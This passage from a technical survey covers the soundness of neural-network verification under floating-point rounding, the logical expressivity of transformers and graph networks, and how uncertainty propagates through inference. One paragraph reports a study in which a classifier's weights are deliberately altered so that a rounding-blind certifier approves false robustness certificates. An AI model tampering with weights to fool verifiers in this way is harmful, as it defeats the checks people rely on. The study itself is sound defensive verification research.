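Szász and colleagues prove three general statements about sums:

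- Interval bounds contain the exact sum, whatever order the verifier uses. If it uses the order in which the machine's result is smallest, the lower bound holds for every order. The same goes for the largest result and the upper bound.
- If the machine may add in any order, there are numbers and a choice of order for which the interval misses a possible result.
- Adding from the largest number to the smallest, or from the largest absolute value to the smallest, does not always give the smallest result.

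A verifier therefore needs the extreme orders but has no simple rule for finding them. Szász and colleagues suspect that the search is NP-hard, as is the closely related problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error. Zonotopes and linear bounds don't avoid the problem, since they offer no advantage over intervals when the inputs are constants. None of the eight verifiers Szász and colleagues tested was practically sound.

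### Proofs that allow for rounding

One response is to make the machine always add in one known order. The smallest and largest results then both come from that order, so intervals computed in the same order, with the same precision and rounding, are practically sound. The proof holds only for that configuration. ONNX files don't record enough detail to specify the configuration, so a few researchers write the network as a C program and verify the program instead.

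Another option is to replace floating-point numbers with fixed-point numbers, which are all multiples of one step, such as 1/256. The sum of two multiples is another multiple, so addition is exact and its order doesn't matter unless the total overflows. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error is bounded. Szász and colleagues mention this as a possible way to achieve soundness in practice. Converting the network to fixed-point numbers changes its behaviour slightly.

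Error analysis can give a single bound that holds for every order of addition. When a machine adds n double-precision numbers, rounding to nearest, a standard result limits the error to about (n − 1) × 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values. For 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³, this bound is about 2 × 2⁻⁵³ × 2⁵⁴ = 4, so the computed sum lies within about 4 of the true value, 1. This is a wider range than [0, 2].

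*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) adds a rounding-error analysis to an existing kind of robustness certificate. The certificate uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning label's lead can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is more than L × ε, no input within distance ε gets another label. This argument fails for the floating-point program, because rounding can make its output jump between arbitrarily close inputs, so no constant L applies. Murray keeps the constant for the real-valued network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within distance ε. The lead must then exceed L × ε by enough to cover that bound.

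Certificates that ignore rounding seem safe enough for a network trained in good faith, but not for one from an untrusted supplier. For three ordinary image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to be of interest. At the usual distances, a search through ordinary 8-bit images found none. Murray then altered the weights of the digit classifier to magnify its rounding errors. The altered classifier still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the old certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. On the other two datasets, it refuted 2.5% and 7.9%.

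Murray's certifier rejects every certificate that the search refuted and, except on CIFAR-10, few valid ones. It takes milliseconds per input. Rocq has checked the theory, apart from some standard facts about matrices that Murray takes as axioms, but the program that applies the theory is unverified Python. The program handles ReLU, which introduces no rounding of its own, but not smooth activation functions such as sigmoid.

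### What TorchLean proves and what it trusts

TorchLean keeps exact and rounded arithmetic side by side, as different meanings of the same graph in Lean. George and colleagues prove how some of these meanings relate:

- Over the real numbers, backpropagation computes the true derivative of any supported graph, given that the derivative rule for each operation is correct.
- Interval bounds contain every output that the graph can give on the region.
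- In a bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit arithmetic, each basic operation returns the exact result, rounded, as long as nothing overflows or becomes undefined.

The last of these lets a theorem about "compute exactly, then round" carry over to the 32-bit definition. Nobody has proved that a particular chip follows that definition. Lean's own fast floating-point numbers are opaque to its proof checker, and code for graphics processors runs outside Lean. TorchLean explicitly assumes that both agree with the formal definition, with conditions on matters such as rounding mode and order of addition. The problem that Szász and colleagues raise therefore remains.

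Explicit arithmetic is also slow. One stage of training a controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with the bit-by-bit definition. Bounds computed in Lean settled six of 30 robustness questions about digit classifiers, while an external verifier settled 13. TorchLean accepts the external results only after Lean has replayed them. Even the six results computed in Lean rely on its fast floating-point numbers, so they are less certain than a proof checked entirely by Lean's kernel.

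### Majority votes and limited attention

Precision also affects which logic fits an architecture. For networks that read text, the logic's variables stand for positions, and a(i) means that the token at position i is "a". First-order logic with majority adds a quantifier M, where M i. φ(i) means that at least half of all positions satisfy φ. The sentence

M i. a(i) ∧ M j. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k,l (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k)

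is true of texts made of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. The first two parts force an even split between the letters, and the last rules out a "b" before an "a".

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, study transformers whose numbers have on the order of log n bits when the text has n tokens. They prove that every such transformer computes the same function as some sentence of their logic. They don't prove the converse, and they believe that many sentences have no matching transformer. d'Avila Garcez and Odense nevertheless list the transformers and the logic as equivalent.

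Precision has to grow with the length of the text because attention weights add up to 1. A format with a fixed number of bits has a smallest positive number, so only a limited number of positions can have a nonzero weight. If a head spreads its attention evenly over too many tokens, every weight rounds to 0. In a common 16-bit format this happens only beyond tens of millions of tokens, but Merrill and Sabharwal put the limit for an 8-bit format at about 2,000.

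A 2023 result by Chiang and colleagues relates fixed-precision transformers to a logic of counting and remainders. Every such transformer can be translated into an equivalent sentence of the logic. Every sentence can also be translated into an equivalent transformer, but that transformer computes with real numbers, so the result doesn't establish that the logic and fixed-precision transformers are equivalent.

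Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, prove that one kind of fixed-precision transformer can express exactly what a temporal logic can. In these transformers, each position attends only to earlier ones and receives no information about its own place in the text. The logic has "and", "not" and one temporal operator, ◇ψ, which means "ψ was true at some earlier position". It can express "an a occurs somewhere before a b", but not that a text alternates a, b, a, b, and so on.

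The harder direction is to build a transformer for ◇ψ when attention is limited. A head that attends evenly to all earlier positions where ψ is true outputs 0 if there are too many of them, just as it does when there are none. A second layer corrects this. The table shows the construction when attention can cover only one position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ is true here | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
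| First head: ψ was true earlier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| Both rows above are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head: the row above was 1 earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First head or second head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head stops working after a limited number of positions, so the second head has few to find. The last row is correct everywhere.

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on a range of artificial languages. The networks generalised perfectly to longer texts for every language within the logic, and made errors for every language outside it, whatever the learning rate or random seed. This is good evidence that the theorem describes trained networks as well as hand-built ones.

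The type of attention affects which logic a transformer corresponds to. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) proves that fixed-precision transformers whose heads attend only to the last k positions correspond exactly to a logic with an operator that reaches back at most k steps. Transformers that mix local and global heads correspond to a logic with both the bounded and the unbounded operator.

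Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, study the original transformer design, where an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output token by token. They prove that with floating-point numbers, and again without information about position, these networks exactly match a logic with operators for counting input tokens and referring back to earlier output. When such a network is used for a yes-or-no question about its input, the result depends only on how often each token occurs, up to some limit. It can detect "exactly five a's" but not "more a's than b's". If the output never ends, it eventually repeats a loop in which no token occurs twice.

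Rounding causes both the limit on counting and the sum with two answers. If a machine starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 in double precision, the total stops rising at 2⁵³.

This theorem assumes that the machine adds numbers in increasing order, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three binary digits, (1 + 4) + 5 is 10, but 1 + (4 + 5) is 8, since 4 + 5 rounds to 8 and 1 + 8 rounds to 8 again. If the machine added numbers in token order, the result could depend on how the tokens are arranged, which the theorem has to exclude. Real hardware follows no such rule, so even a theorem about floating-point transformers describes an idealised machine. If the order varies from run to run, the network no longer computes a single function that a formula could match.

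### Counting neighbours, counting nodes

Graph neural networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with the sum (or another summary) of its neighbours' numbers. If nodes labelled p start at 1 and the others at 0, one layer can find the nodes with at least five neighbours labelled p.

Graded modal logic can state such properties, because its basic operator means "at least k neighbours satisfy φ". In 2020, Barceló and colleagues proved that, among the properties definable in first-order logic, graph networks with real numbers express exactly those definable in graded modal logic. The result does not cover properties that first-order logic cannot define, such as "more neighbours labelled p than q".

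Barceló and colleagues also studied networks with a readout, which gives every node a summary of the whole graph. They proved that these networks can compute every property definable in C², first-order logic with only two variables and counting quantifiers ("there are at least k"). They left the converse as an open problem, but some later papers, including d'Avila Garcez and Odense's, report the result as an equivalence.

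Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, prove that the converse is false. Suppose everyone in a tournament plays everyone else once, and each match is an edge from the winner to the loser. Their counterexample is the property that the players form a strict ranking, in which everyone beats everyone below them. First-order logic can define this property with three variables ("if x beat y and y beat z, then x beat z"), but they prove that C² cannot define it.

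A network with three layers can check it:

1. A player with n losses gets the number 10ⁿ.
2. Each player adds up the numbers of everyone who won against them.
3. The readout checks that all the numbers from step 1 differ, and that a player with n losses has a sum made of n ones.

With four players in a strict ranking, the numbers are 1, 10, 100 and 1000, and the sums are 0, 1, 11 and 111.

The method depends on exact arithmetic, and a number written as 17 ones already has too many digits for double precision. *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026) shows that plain sums, without powers of ten, are enough to go beyond C². It also shows that limiting either how nodes combine their neighbours' numbers or how many neighbours a node can have removes this extra power. The first-order properties that remain are exactly those expressible in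 graded modal logic with the added operator "at least k nodes in the whole graph satisfy φ".

Floating-point numbers have a similar effect. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues, 2025) compares real and floating-point arithmetic for graph transformers, where every node attends to all the others, and for hybrids that also combine neighbours' numbers. The last row of the table comes from *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2024), which studies networks that repeat one layer until a node reaches an accepting state.

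| Network | Logic for real numbers | Logic for floating-point numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | all of C² and more | at least k neighbours; at least k nodes in the graph |
| Graph transformer | some node in the graph | at least k nodes in the graph |
| Hybrid | at least k neighbours; some node in the graph | at least k neighbours; at least k nodes in the graph |
| Recurrent | infinite "or" of graded modal formulas | finite set of modal rules with counting |

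The floating-point results are absolute equivalences, which hold for all properties, given assumptions such as a fixed order of addition. The real-number results in the first three rows cover only first-order properties. The floating-point logic in the first row is only part of C². For example, C² can express that some node labelled p is not a neighbour, but the floating-point logic has no general way to express this. Rounding therefore removes the networks' ability to express properties outside C², and some properties within it.

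Rounding can also add abilities. With real numbers, a graph transformer can tell whether more nodes are labelled p than q, but not whether at least ten are labelled p, because averaging preserves only proportions. With floating-point numbers, it can tell whether at least ten nodes are labelled p, but not whether more are labelled p than q. Attention weights round to 0 when they are spread over too many nodes, which lets the network detect absolute numbers.

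Recurrent networks provide the best case for ignoring the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic. With unrestricted real arithmetic, they can express even properties that no algorithm can decide, which floating-point networks cannot. But Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues prove that both kinds of network express the same properties among those definable in monadic second-order logic, which can quantify over sets of nodes as well as single nodes. This large class includes whether a path leads from one node to a node labelled p.

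Modal logic also describes networks that contain other networks. In a fibred network, the activity of one network can change the weights of another embedded in it. Logicians fibre modal logics by putting all their operators into one language and using functions that map a point in one logic's model to a model of another. *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories* (2025) gives each layer of each component network its own modal operator and states an exact correspondence between the combined logic and the fibred networks.

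### Deciding what a transformer accepts

Suppose a transformer should accept only texts in which every key is followed by a value. Checking this means deciding whether it accepts any text that breaks the rule. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study the simplest question of this kind, which is whether a transformer accepts any text at all. The answer depends on the arithmetic:

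| Arithmetic | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
| Unlimited precision | no |
| About log n bits for n tokens | no |
| Fixed number of bits | yes, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard |
| Any computable arithmetic, texts of at most n tokens | yes; NP-complete if n is written in unary, NEXPTIME-complete if in binary |

NEXPTIME contains the problems whose positive answers a computer can check in exponential time. The two negative results hold for transformers with sufficiently expressive attention and position information. They rule out an automatic verifier that is sound and complete for all such networks, but not one that sometimes returns no answer.

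Translating a log-precision transformer into first-order logic with majority doesn't avoid this problem, because whether a sentence of that logic has a model is undecidable. *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (2020) proves this even for sentences with only two variables.

Reasoning in a smaller logic can still take a lot of computation. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each head picks out a single position, taking the leftmost or rightmost if several are tied. These correspond to full linear temporal logic, which has operators for "since" and "until". Every such transformer has an equivalent formula that is at most exponentially larger, and some have no equivalent formula much shorter than that bound. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all, or whether two accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete,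 which places both problems among the hardest that can be solved with exponential memory.

The reason is that a small transformer of this kind can count to a doubly exponential number, so the shortest text it accepts may be doubly exponentially long. The result also holds for fixed precision if the machine evaluates its sums in a fixed order. In practice, networks have an input length limit that a text that long would exceed. With such a limit, the question is NP-complete in the length limit for transformers covered by Sälzer and colleagues' theorem. Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is in the same complexity class.

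## Whether approximate truth survives logical inference

Suppose a network processes a medical record and assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of ten sentences about the patient, and a rule then derives a conclusion that requires all ten. Entailment guarantees that the conclusion is true if all ten sentences are true, but it doesn't determine how much to trust the conclusion when each sentence is only nearly certain.

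### Adding up the uncertainty

Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, define the uncertainty of a sentence as the probability that it is false. In a valid inference, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. This result is usually named after Adams, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Suppes with establishing it first, in 1966.

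If an inference is valid, its conclusion can be false only where at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is false, so the probability that the conclusion is false is also at most that sum.

Ten premises, each with uncertainty 0.05, therefore guarantee only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5. For example, among twenty equally likely cases, the first premise might be false only in case 1, the second only in case 2, and so on. Each premise is then true in 19 of the 20 cases, but all ten are true together in only 10. The table compares this guarantee with two other ways of combining the numbers.

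| Premises, each with probability 0.95 | Guaranteed | If independent | Taking the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

The third column is right only if the errors are independent, which is a poor assumption for ten outputs of one network that share most of their weights. The last column is right only if the premises all fail in the same cases, so it is unsound as a general rule for probabilities. All three columns depend on the network's outputs of 0.95 being right 95% of the time. If they are right only 80% of the time, five of them are enough to remove the guarantee.

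Adams and Levine also prove that no tighter bound holds in general. If the premises are consistent and the inference needs all of them, some probability assignment makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or makes the conclusion certainly false if that sum exceeds 1.

Approximate truth therefore survives any one inference if the premises are probable enough. A conclusion drawn from 1,000 premises has probability at least 0.95 if each premise has probability at least 0.99995. But no fixed threshold for "nearly true" works for every number of premises. In the lottery paradox, each of a thousand tickets has a 0.999 probability of losing, but together the thousand sentences "this ticket loses" entail that no ticket wins, which is certainly false.

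### Premises that an argument can spare

Adams and Levine think real arguments avoid this collapse through redundancy. In their example, a telephone survey of 1,000 people finds 629 who report being Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on every report. If each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, the uncertainties add up to 10, which gives no guarantee about the conclusion's probability.

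The conclusion "at least 600 are Democrats" is false only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong. A refined version of the theorem divides each premise's uncertainty by the size of the smallest set of premises, including that one, without which the conclusion no longer follows. Here that size is 30, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 629 × 0.01 / 30, or about 0.21, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty is below one in a billion.

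The gap between 0.21 and one in a billion comes entirely from assuming independence. Adams and Levine call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but only such an assumption justifies relying on it. A designer who can't justify independence can still write rules whose conclusions hold even if a few outputs are wrong.

### What the three kinds of "and" compute

The rule about birds in the discussion of training targets combined 0.8 for wings with 0.6 for feathers, which gave 0.6 in Gödel logic, 0.48 in product logic and 0.4 in Łukasiewicz logic. If the inputs are probabilities, these results are respectively the conjunction's highest possible probability, its probability under independence, and its lowest possible probability.

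The lowest value follows from the fact that "A or B" cannot have a probability above 1:

P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1.

No higher bound is sound. Among ten equally likely animals, eight might have wings and six might have feathers, including the two without wings. Only four would then have both. For ten premises of 0.95 each, the Łukasiewicz "and" subtracts 0.05 for each premise after the first and gives 0.5, the same as Adams's bound.

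The Łukasiewicz value is still only a bound. If A has probability 0.8, so does "A and A", but the formula gives 0.6. Probabilities of the parts don't determine the probability of the whole, so a sound calculation has to carry a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every sentence:

| Sentence | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | max(0, l₁ + l₂ − 1) | min(u₁, u₂) |
| A or B | max(l₁, l₂) | min(1, u₁ + u₂) |
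| not A | 1 − u₁ | 1 − l₁ |

These rules lose precision as interval arithmetic on a network does, because they do not account for letters shared between parts of a formula. If A has probability 0.5, the rules bound the probability of "A and not A" between 0 and 0.5, although it is 0. Hailperin showed how to compute the best possible bounds by linear programming, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the computation quickly becomes infeasible.

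Extra premises can also widen the range. Suppose a rule gives its conclusion a probability of 0.9 whenever its condition holds. If the condition has probability 0.9, the conclusion's probability lies between 0.81 and 0.91. If the rule instead needs three conditions that each have probability 0.9, the range is 0.63 to 0.93. Wallmann and Kleiter (2014), in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study this effect, which they call degradation, in several forms of argument.

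Whether taking the minimum is correct depends on what the numbers measure. If they are degrees of truth in Gödel logic, and both A and "if A then B" have at least the value 0.95, then so does B, and this bound holds through a chain of any number of such rules. In Łukasiewicz logic, the guaranteed degree falls by up to 0.05 with each such rule. If a designer trains a network with the Gödel connectives and then reads its outputs as probabilities, the Gödel guarantee no longer applies.

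### Why no threshold is safe everywhere

Many systems avoid this arithmetic by rounding. If the score for "bird" reaches a threshold, the system treats the sentence as true and applies classical logic.

A threshold on a network's score has to be fragile somewhere if the network is continuous and the region is connected, meaning that a continuous path joins any two inputs. Suppose one picture scores 0.9 and another 0.1. Along any path between them, the score takes every value from 0.1 to 0.9. So for any threshold in that range, some accepted inputs are arbitrarily close to rejected ones, and two pictures that nobody could tell apart give the reasoner contradictory premises.

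The argument doesn't apply to discrete inputs, such as texts, or to switches that are either 0 or 1. For continuous inputs, a Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the score can change. If an input's score differs from the threshold by m, every input less than m/L away gets the same verdict. With L = 2 and a threshold of 0.5, a picture that scores 0.9 gets the same verdict as every picture less than 0.2 away. Only inputs with scores near the threshold are in doubt, and the system can decline to answer for those.

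Such a bound can turn tests into a proof. In the small network from the introduction, the output changes by at most 1,000 times the change in x. With tests at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, every input is within 0.0005 of a test, so if all 1,001 outputs had been 0, the output could never have exceeded 0.5. The test at 0.334 actually gives 1. For a network with L = 100, the 101 tests in the introduction would have been enough for the same guarantee. When a network has many inputs, a grid needs far too many points, which is why certificates like Murray's cover the neighbourhood of one input at a time.

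### Decisions with a tolerance

*δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) shows how to reason soundly about real numbers when exact answers cannot be computed. No algorithm can decide every sentence of the form "there are numbers x, y, … such that …" if the sentences may use addition, multiplication and the sine function. Gao and colleagues instead require every variable to range over a bounded interval and let the user choose a tolerance δ > 0.

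Their algorithm then always stops with one of two answers:

- The sentence is true.
- The sentence becomes false if we require every inequality in it to hold with δ to spare.

Both answers are correct whenever the algorithm gives them. For some sentences both are correct, and it may return either.

The method computes one number for the whole sentence, called its margin. The inequality t > 0 has margin t. The margin of "A and B" is the minimum of the margins of A and B, and the margin of "A or B" is the maximum. "For all x" takes the minimum over the range of x, and "there is an x" takes the maximum. The algorithm computes the margin with an error below δ/4 and compares the result with δ/2. If the result is at least δ/2, the true margin is above δ/4, so the sentence is true. Otherwise, the true margin is below 3δ/4, so the sentence can't hold with a margin of δ or more.

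The minimum works here because each number measures the margin by which an inequality holds. If one inequality holds by 0.3 and another by 0.2, both hold by at least 0.2.

Take three claims about the small network, whose highest output is exactly 1, with δ = 0.01:

| Claim for all x from 0 to 1 | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 1.5 | 0.5 | true |
| y ≤ 1 | 0 | false with 0.01 to spare |
| y ≤ 0.5 | −0.5 | false with 0.01 to spare |

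The algorithm gives the same answer for the second claim, which is true, and the third, which is false. Checking their negations distinguishes them. "Some x gives y > 0.5" has a margin of 0.5, so the algorithm reports that it is true. "Some x gives y > 1" has a margin of 0, so the algorithm can't confirm it either, even with a smaller δ. The claim y ≤ 1 holds with a margin of 0, and only claims like this remain undecided at every tolerance.

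This is a good pattern for sound approximate reasoning because the error is one-sided. In a safety check, the answer "true" means the system is safe, so the sentence can serve as a premise with no uncertainty. The other answer means that a small, known perturbation would make the system unsafe, which an engineer would probably want to know. If rounding changes each quantity in the sentence by less than δ, proving the strengthened sentence also shows that the original sentence holds for the network as the machine computes it.

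Inexact answers need more care because their errors can add up. If we know only that each of 100 quantities exceeds the next by at most 0.01, the first may exceed the last by as much as 0.99.

Gao and colleagues prove that some classes of sentences remain undecidable if either the bounds or the tolerance is missing. With both, deciding "there are" sentences that use exponentials and sines is NP-complete, like ordinary satisfiability. The theorem covers networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, so verifying them to within a tolerance is always possible, though it may take exponential time. Gao's group built a solver called dReal on this theory. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also produces proofs of its answers, which an interactive theorem prover can check.

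### What a vector can record

A reasoner may receive its premises as an embedding, a vector meant to record the information a network has about something. Schockaert (2022), in *Embeddings as Epistemic States*, asks when a network can combine such vectors without losing or adding information. A vector records a property if the property's score for that vector is positive. Pooling two vectors, for example by averaging them, should give a vector that records every property recorded by either one, and no others.

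All the standard pooling methods can achieve this if they have at least as many dimensions as there are properties. In propositional logic, each property has the form "this interpretation is impossible". Five propositional letters therefore require 32 dimensions, and twenty require more than a million, unless background knowledge already excludes some interpretations.

The choice between "score above 0" and "score at least 0" matters. Suppose that scores are continuous, pooling takes the average, and a vector has a property if its score is at least 0. Let e lack the property and f have it. Their average must have it, and so must the average of that vector with e. Repeating this step gives vectors that approach e, all with scores of at least 0. By continuity, e's score is also at least 0, which contradicts the assumption that e lacks the property. The property therefore holds of every vector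 or of none.

If the criterion is "above 0", averaging works when all coordinates are non-negative. But the evidence for a property can shrink towards 0 as more vectors enter the average, and on a real machine it eventually rounds to 0.

Reading the result is also difficult. Suppose each of two properties holds when its own coordinate is positive, and a linear classifier must accept a vector when both hold. For any positive a, it must accept (a, b) for every positive b, however small, but reject (a, 0). Its score must therefore be exactly 0 at (a, 0), and likewise at (0, b). A linear score that is 0 along both axes is 0 everywhere, so the classifier accepts nothing. Schockaert proves that linear classifiers fail for propositional formulas in most cases. The two exceptions are pooling by the largest value of each coordinate, if the coordinates have an upper limit, and multiplying non-negative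 coordinates. Graph neural networks mostly add or average, which may help explain why they do worse on reasoning tasks than their theoretical power suggests.

Embeddings can also introduce false rules. A popular approach represents each person or place as a point in space and each relation as a range of displacements between points. Following one relation and then another adds their displacements, so the order of the relations makes no difference. Schockaert (2026), in *Geometric Representations of Relational Knowledge for Neuro-symbolic Reasoning*, points out that if such an embedding captures "your mother's brother is your uncle", it also captures "your brother's mother is your uncle".

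More flexible shapes avoid this error, but some still introduce unwanted rules. Suppose the relation r contains displacements of 1 and 3. If its range has no gaps, it also contains 1.5, so following r twice can give a displacement of 3, even though the original facts support only 2, 4 and 6. For a broad class of rules, recent constructions capture exactly the rules that follow in a fixed number of steps. They typically need unrealistically many dimensions, and in some of them a tiny change in a coordinate can have a large effect.

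Good predictions don't show that an embedding respects the logic. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) tested embeddings on axioms of the form "whatever is both C and D is E". Two systems almost always ranked contradictory axioms above entailed ones, scoring 0.02 to 0.05 where guessing would score 0.5. Their training loss did not depend on the size of the region for E. A third system, which represents conjunction as the exact intersection of two boxes, scored 0.39.

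### Must inference be exact?

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) argues that approximation is the wrong foundation, because a system generalises beyond its training data only if its computation there has the same structure as the process that generated the data. An exact computation can still involve values between true and false. Correctly calculating a probability from given probabilities passes the paper's test, while a trained classifier with a hard threshold fails it. Logic Tensor Networks fail because trained networks still supply the truth values when the system answers a question. Differentiable inductive logic programming passes because it uses graded values only during training and then extracts an ordinary logic program.

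Errors compound over a chain of steps, as they do from layer to layer in the crosscoder proofs. The table shows the effect for 20 stages that each add an error of 0.0001.

| Each stage multiplies earlier errors by | Bound after 20 stages |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 105 |
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | less than 0.0002 |

An exact stage adds no error, so a chain of exact stages is exact. But the last two rows weaken the general claim, because small errors stay small in a chain that doesn't amplify them.

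In the main experiment, networks learned sin(x² + y²) from points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, then had to predict it up to a distance of 4. A search through formulas found the exact expression. Because the sine repeats, 56.3% of the distant points have values of x² + y² that either fall within the training range or differ from a value in it by a whole number of periods. The formula's error on these points was about 10⁻¹⁶. A group of six networks had an error of 4.43, although the true values lie between −1 and 1.

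The search succeeded because someone had included sine among its building blocks. When Rocha and colleagues removed it, the search returned a wrong formula. They accept the general point and argue that people supplied the right structure in every successful case they review. They also note that a ReLU network can learn |x| on a short interval and extrapolate it correctly to any distance, because the network is also piecewise linear.

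The claim is hard to refute as it stands. Very good performance on unfamiliar inputs counts only as accuracy, so nothing short of exact agreement under adversarial tests would count against the criterion. The criterion is also stricter than many uses require. If a score is 0.3 above the threshold and its error is provably below 0.1, the conclusion is correct despite the error in the score.

### Exact gates and checked proofs

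ReLU networks can reason exactly. On inputs of 0 and 1, the neurons that compute the Łukasiewicz connectives act as ordinary logic gates. In *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) replace each gate of a circuit with a small ReLU network of this sort. They prove that the resulting network reproduces essentially any circuit exactly on a digital computer, including arithmetic that overflows, if the weights have slightly more precision than the data. The number of neurons grows with the number of gates.

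Networks can also stop errors from building up. The function 3x − 1, clipped to [0, 1], maps values of at most 1/3 to 0 and values of at least 2/3 to 1. A network that applies it after every gate removes any error of up to 1/3 before the next gate. Values between 1/3 and 2/3 still give intermediate results, as they must in any continuous network.

A network built from such gates would satisfy Rocha and colleagues, since it has the structure of the circuit. The disagreement is therefore about training. Kratsios and colleagues ask what a perfectly trained network could compute, and their theorem gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find the weights such a network needs.

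Another reply is that the network doesn't have to be exact if something else checks its work. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks.

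Without the checker, if each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, the uncertainties would add up to 17, and Adams's bound would guarantee nothing. Even if the errors were independent, the whole proof would have only about a 4 in 100 million chance of being right. Lean's checker applies exact rules to every step, so the remaining uncertainty doesn't grow with the length of the proof. The checker might not work correctly, though independent checks make it more likely that it does. The formal statement might also not express the Riemann hypothesis, but people can read it for themselves.

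The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, so the proof counts against any view that an approximate system can't help find correct results missing from its training data. It is compatible with Rocha and colleagues' other, narrower claim that a trained network may guide a search as long as an exact procedure produces the final answer. This approach works when the premises are axioms. If a premise is instead a network's judgment that a scan shows a tumour, Lean can check every step that follows, but the conclusion may still be as uncertain as that judgment.
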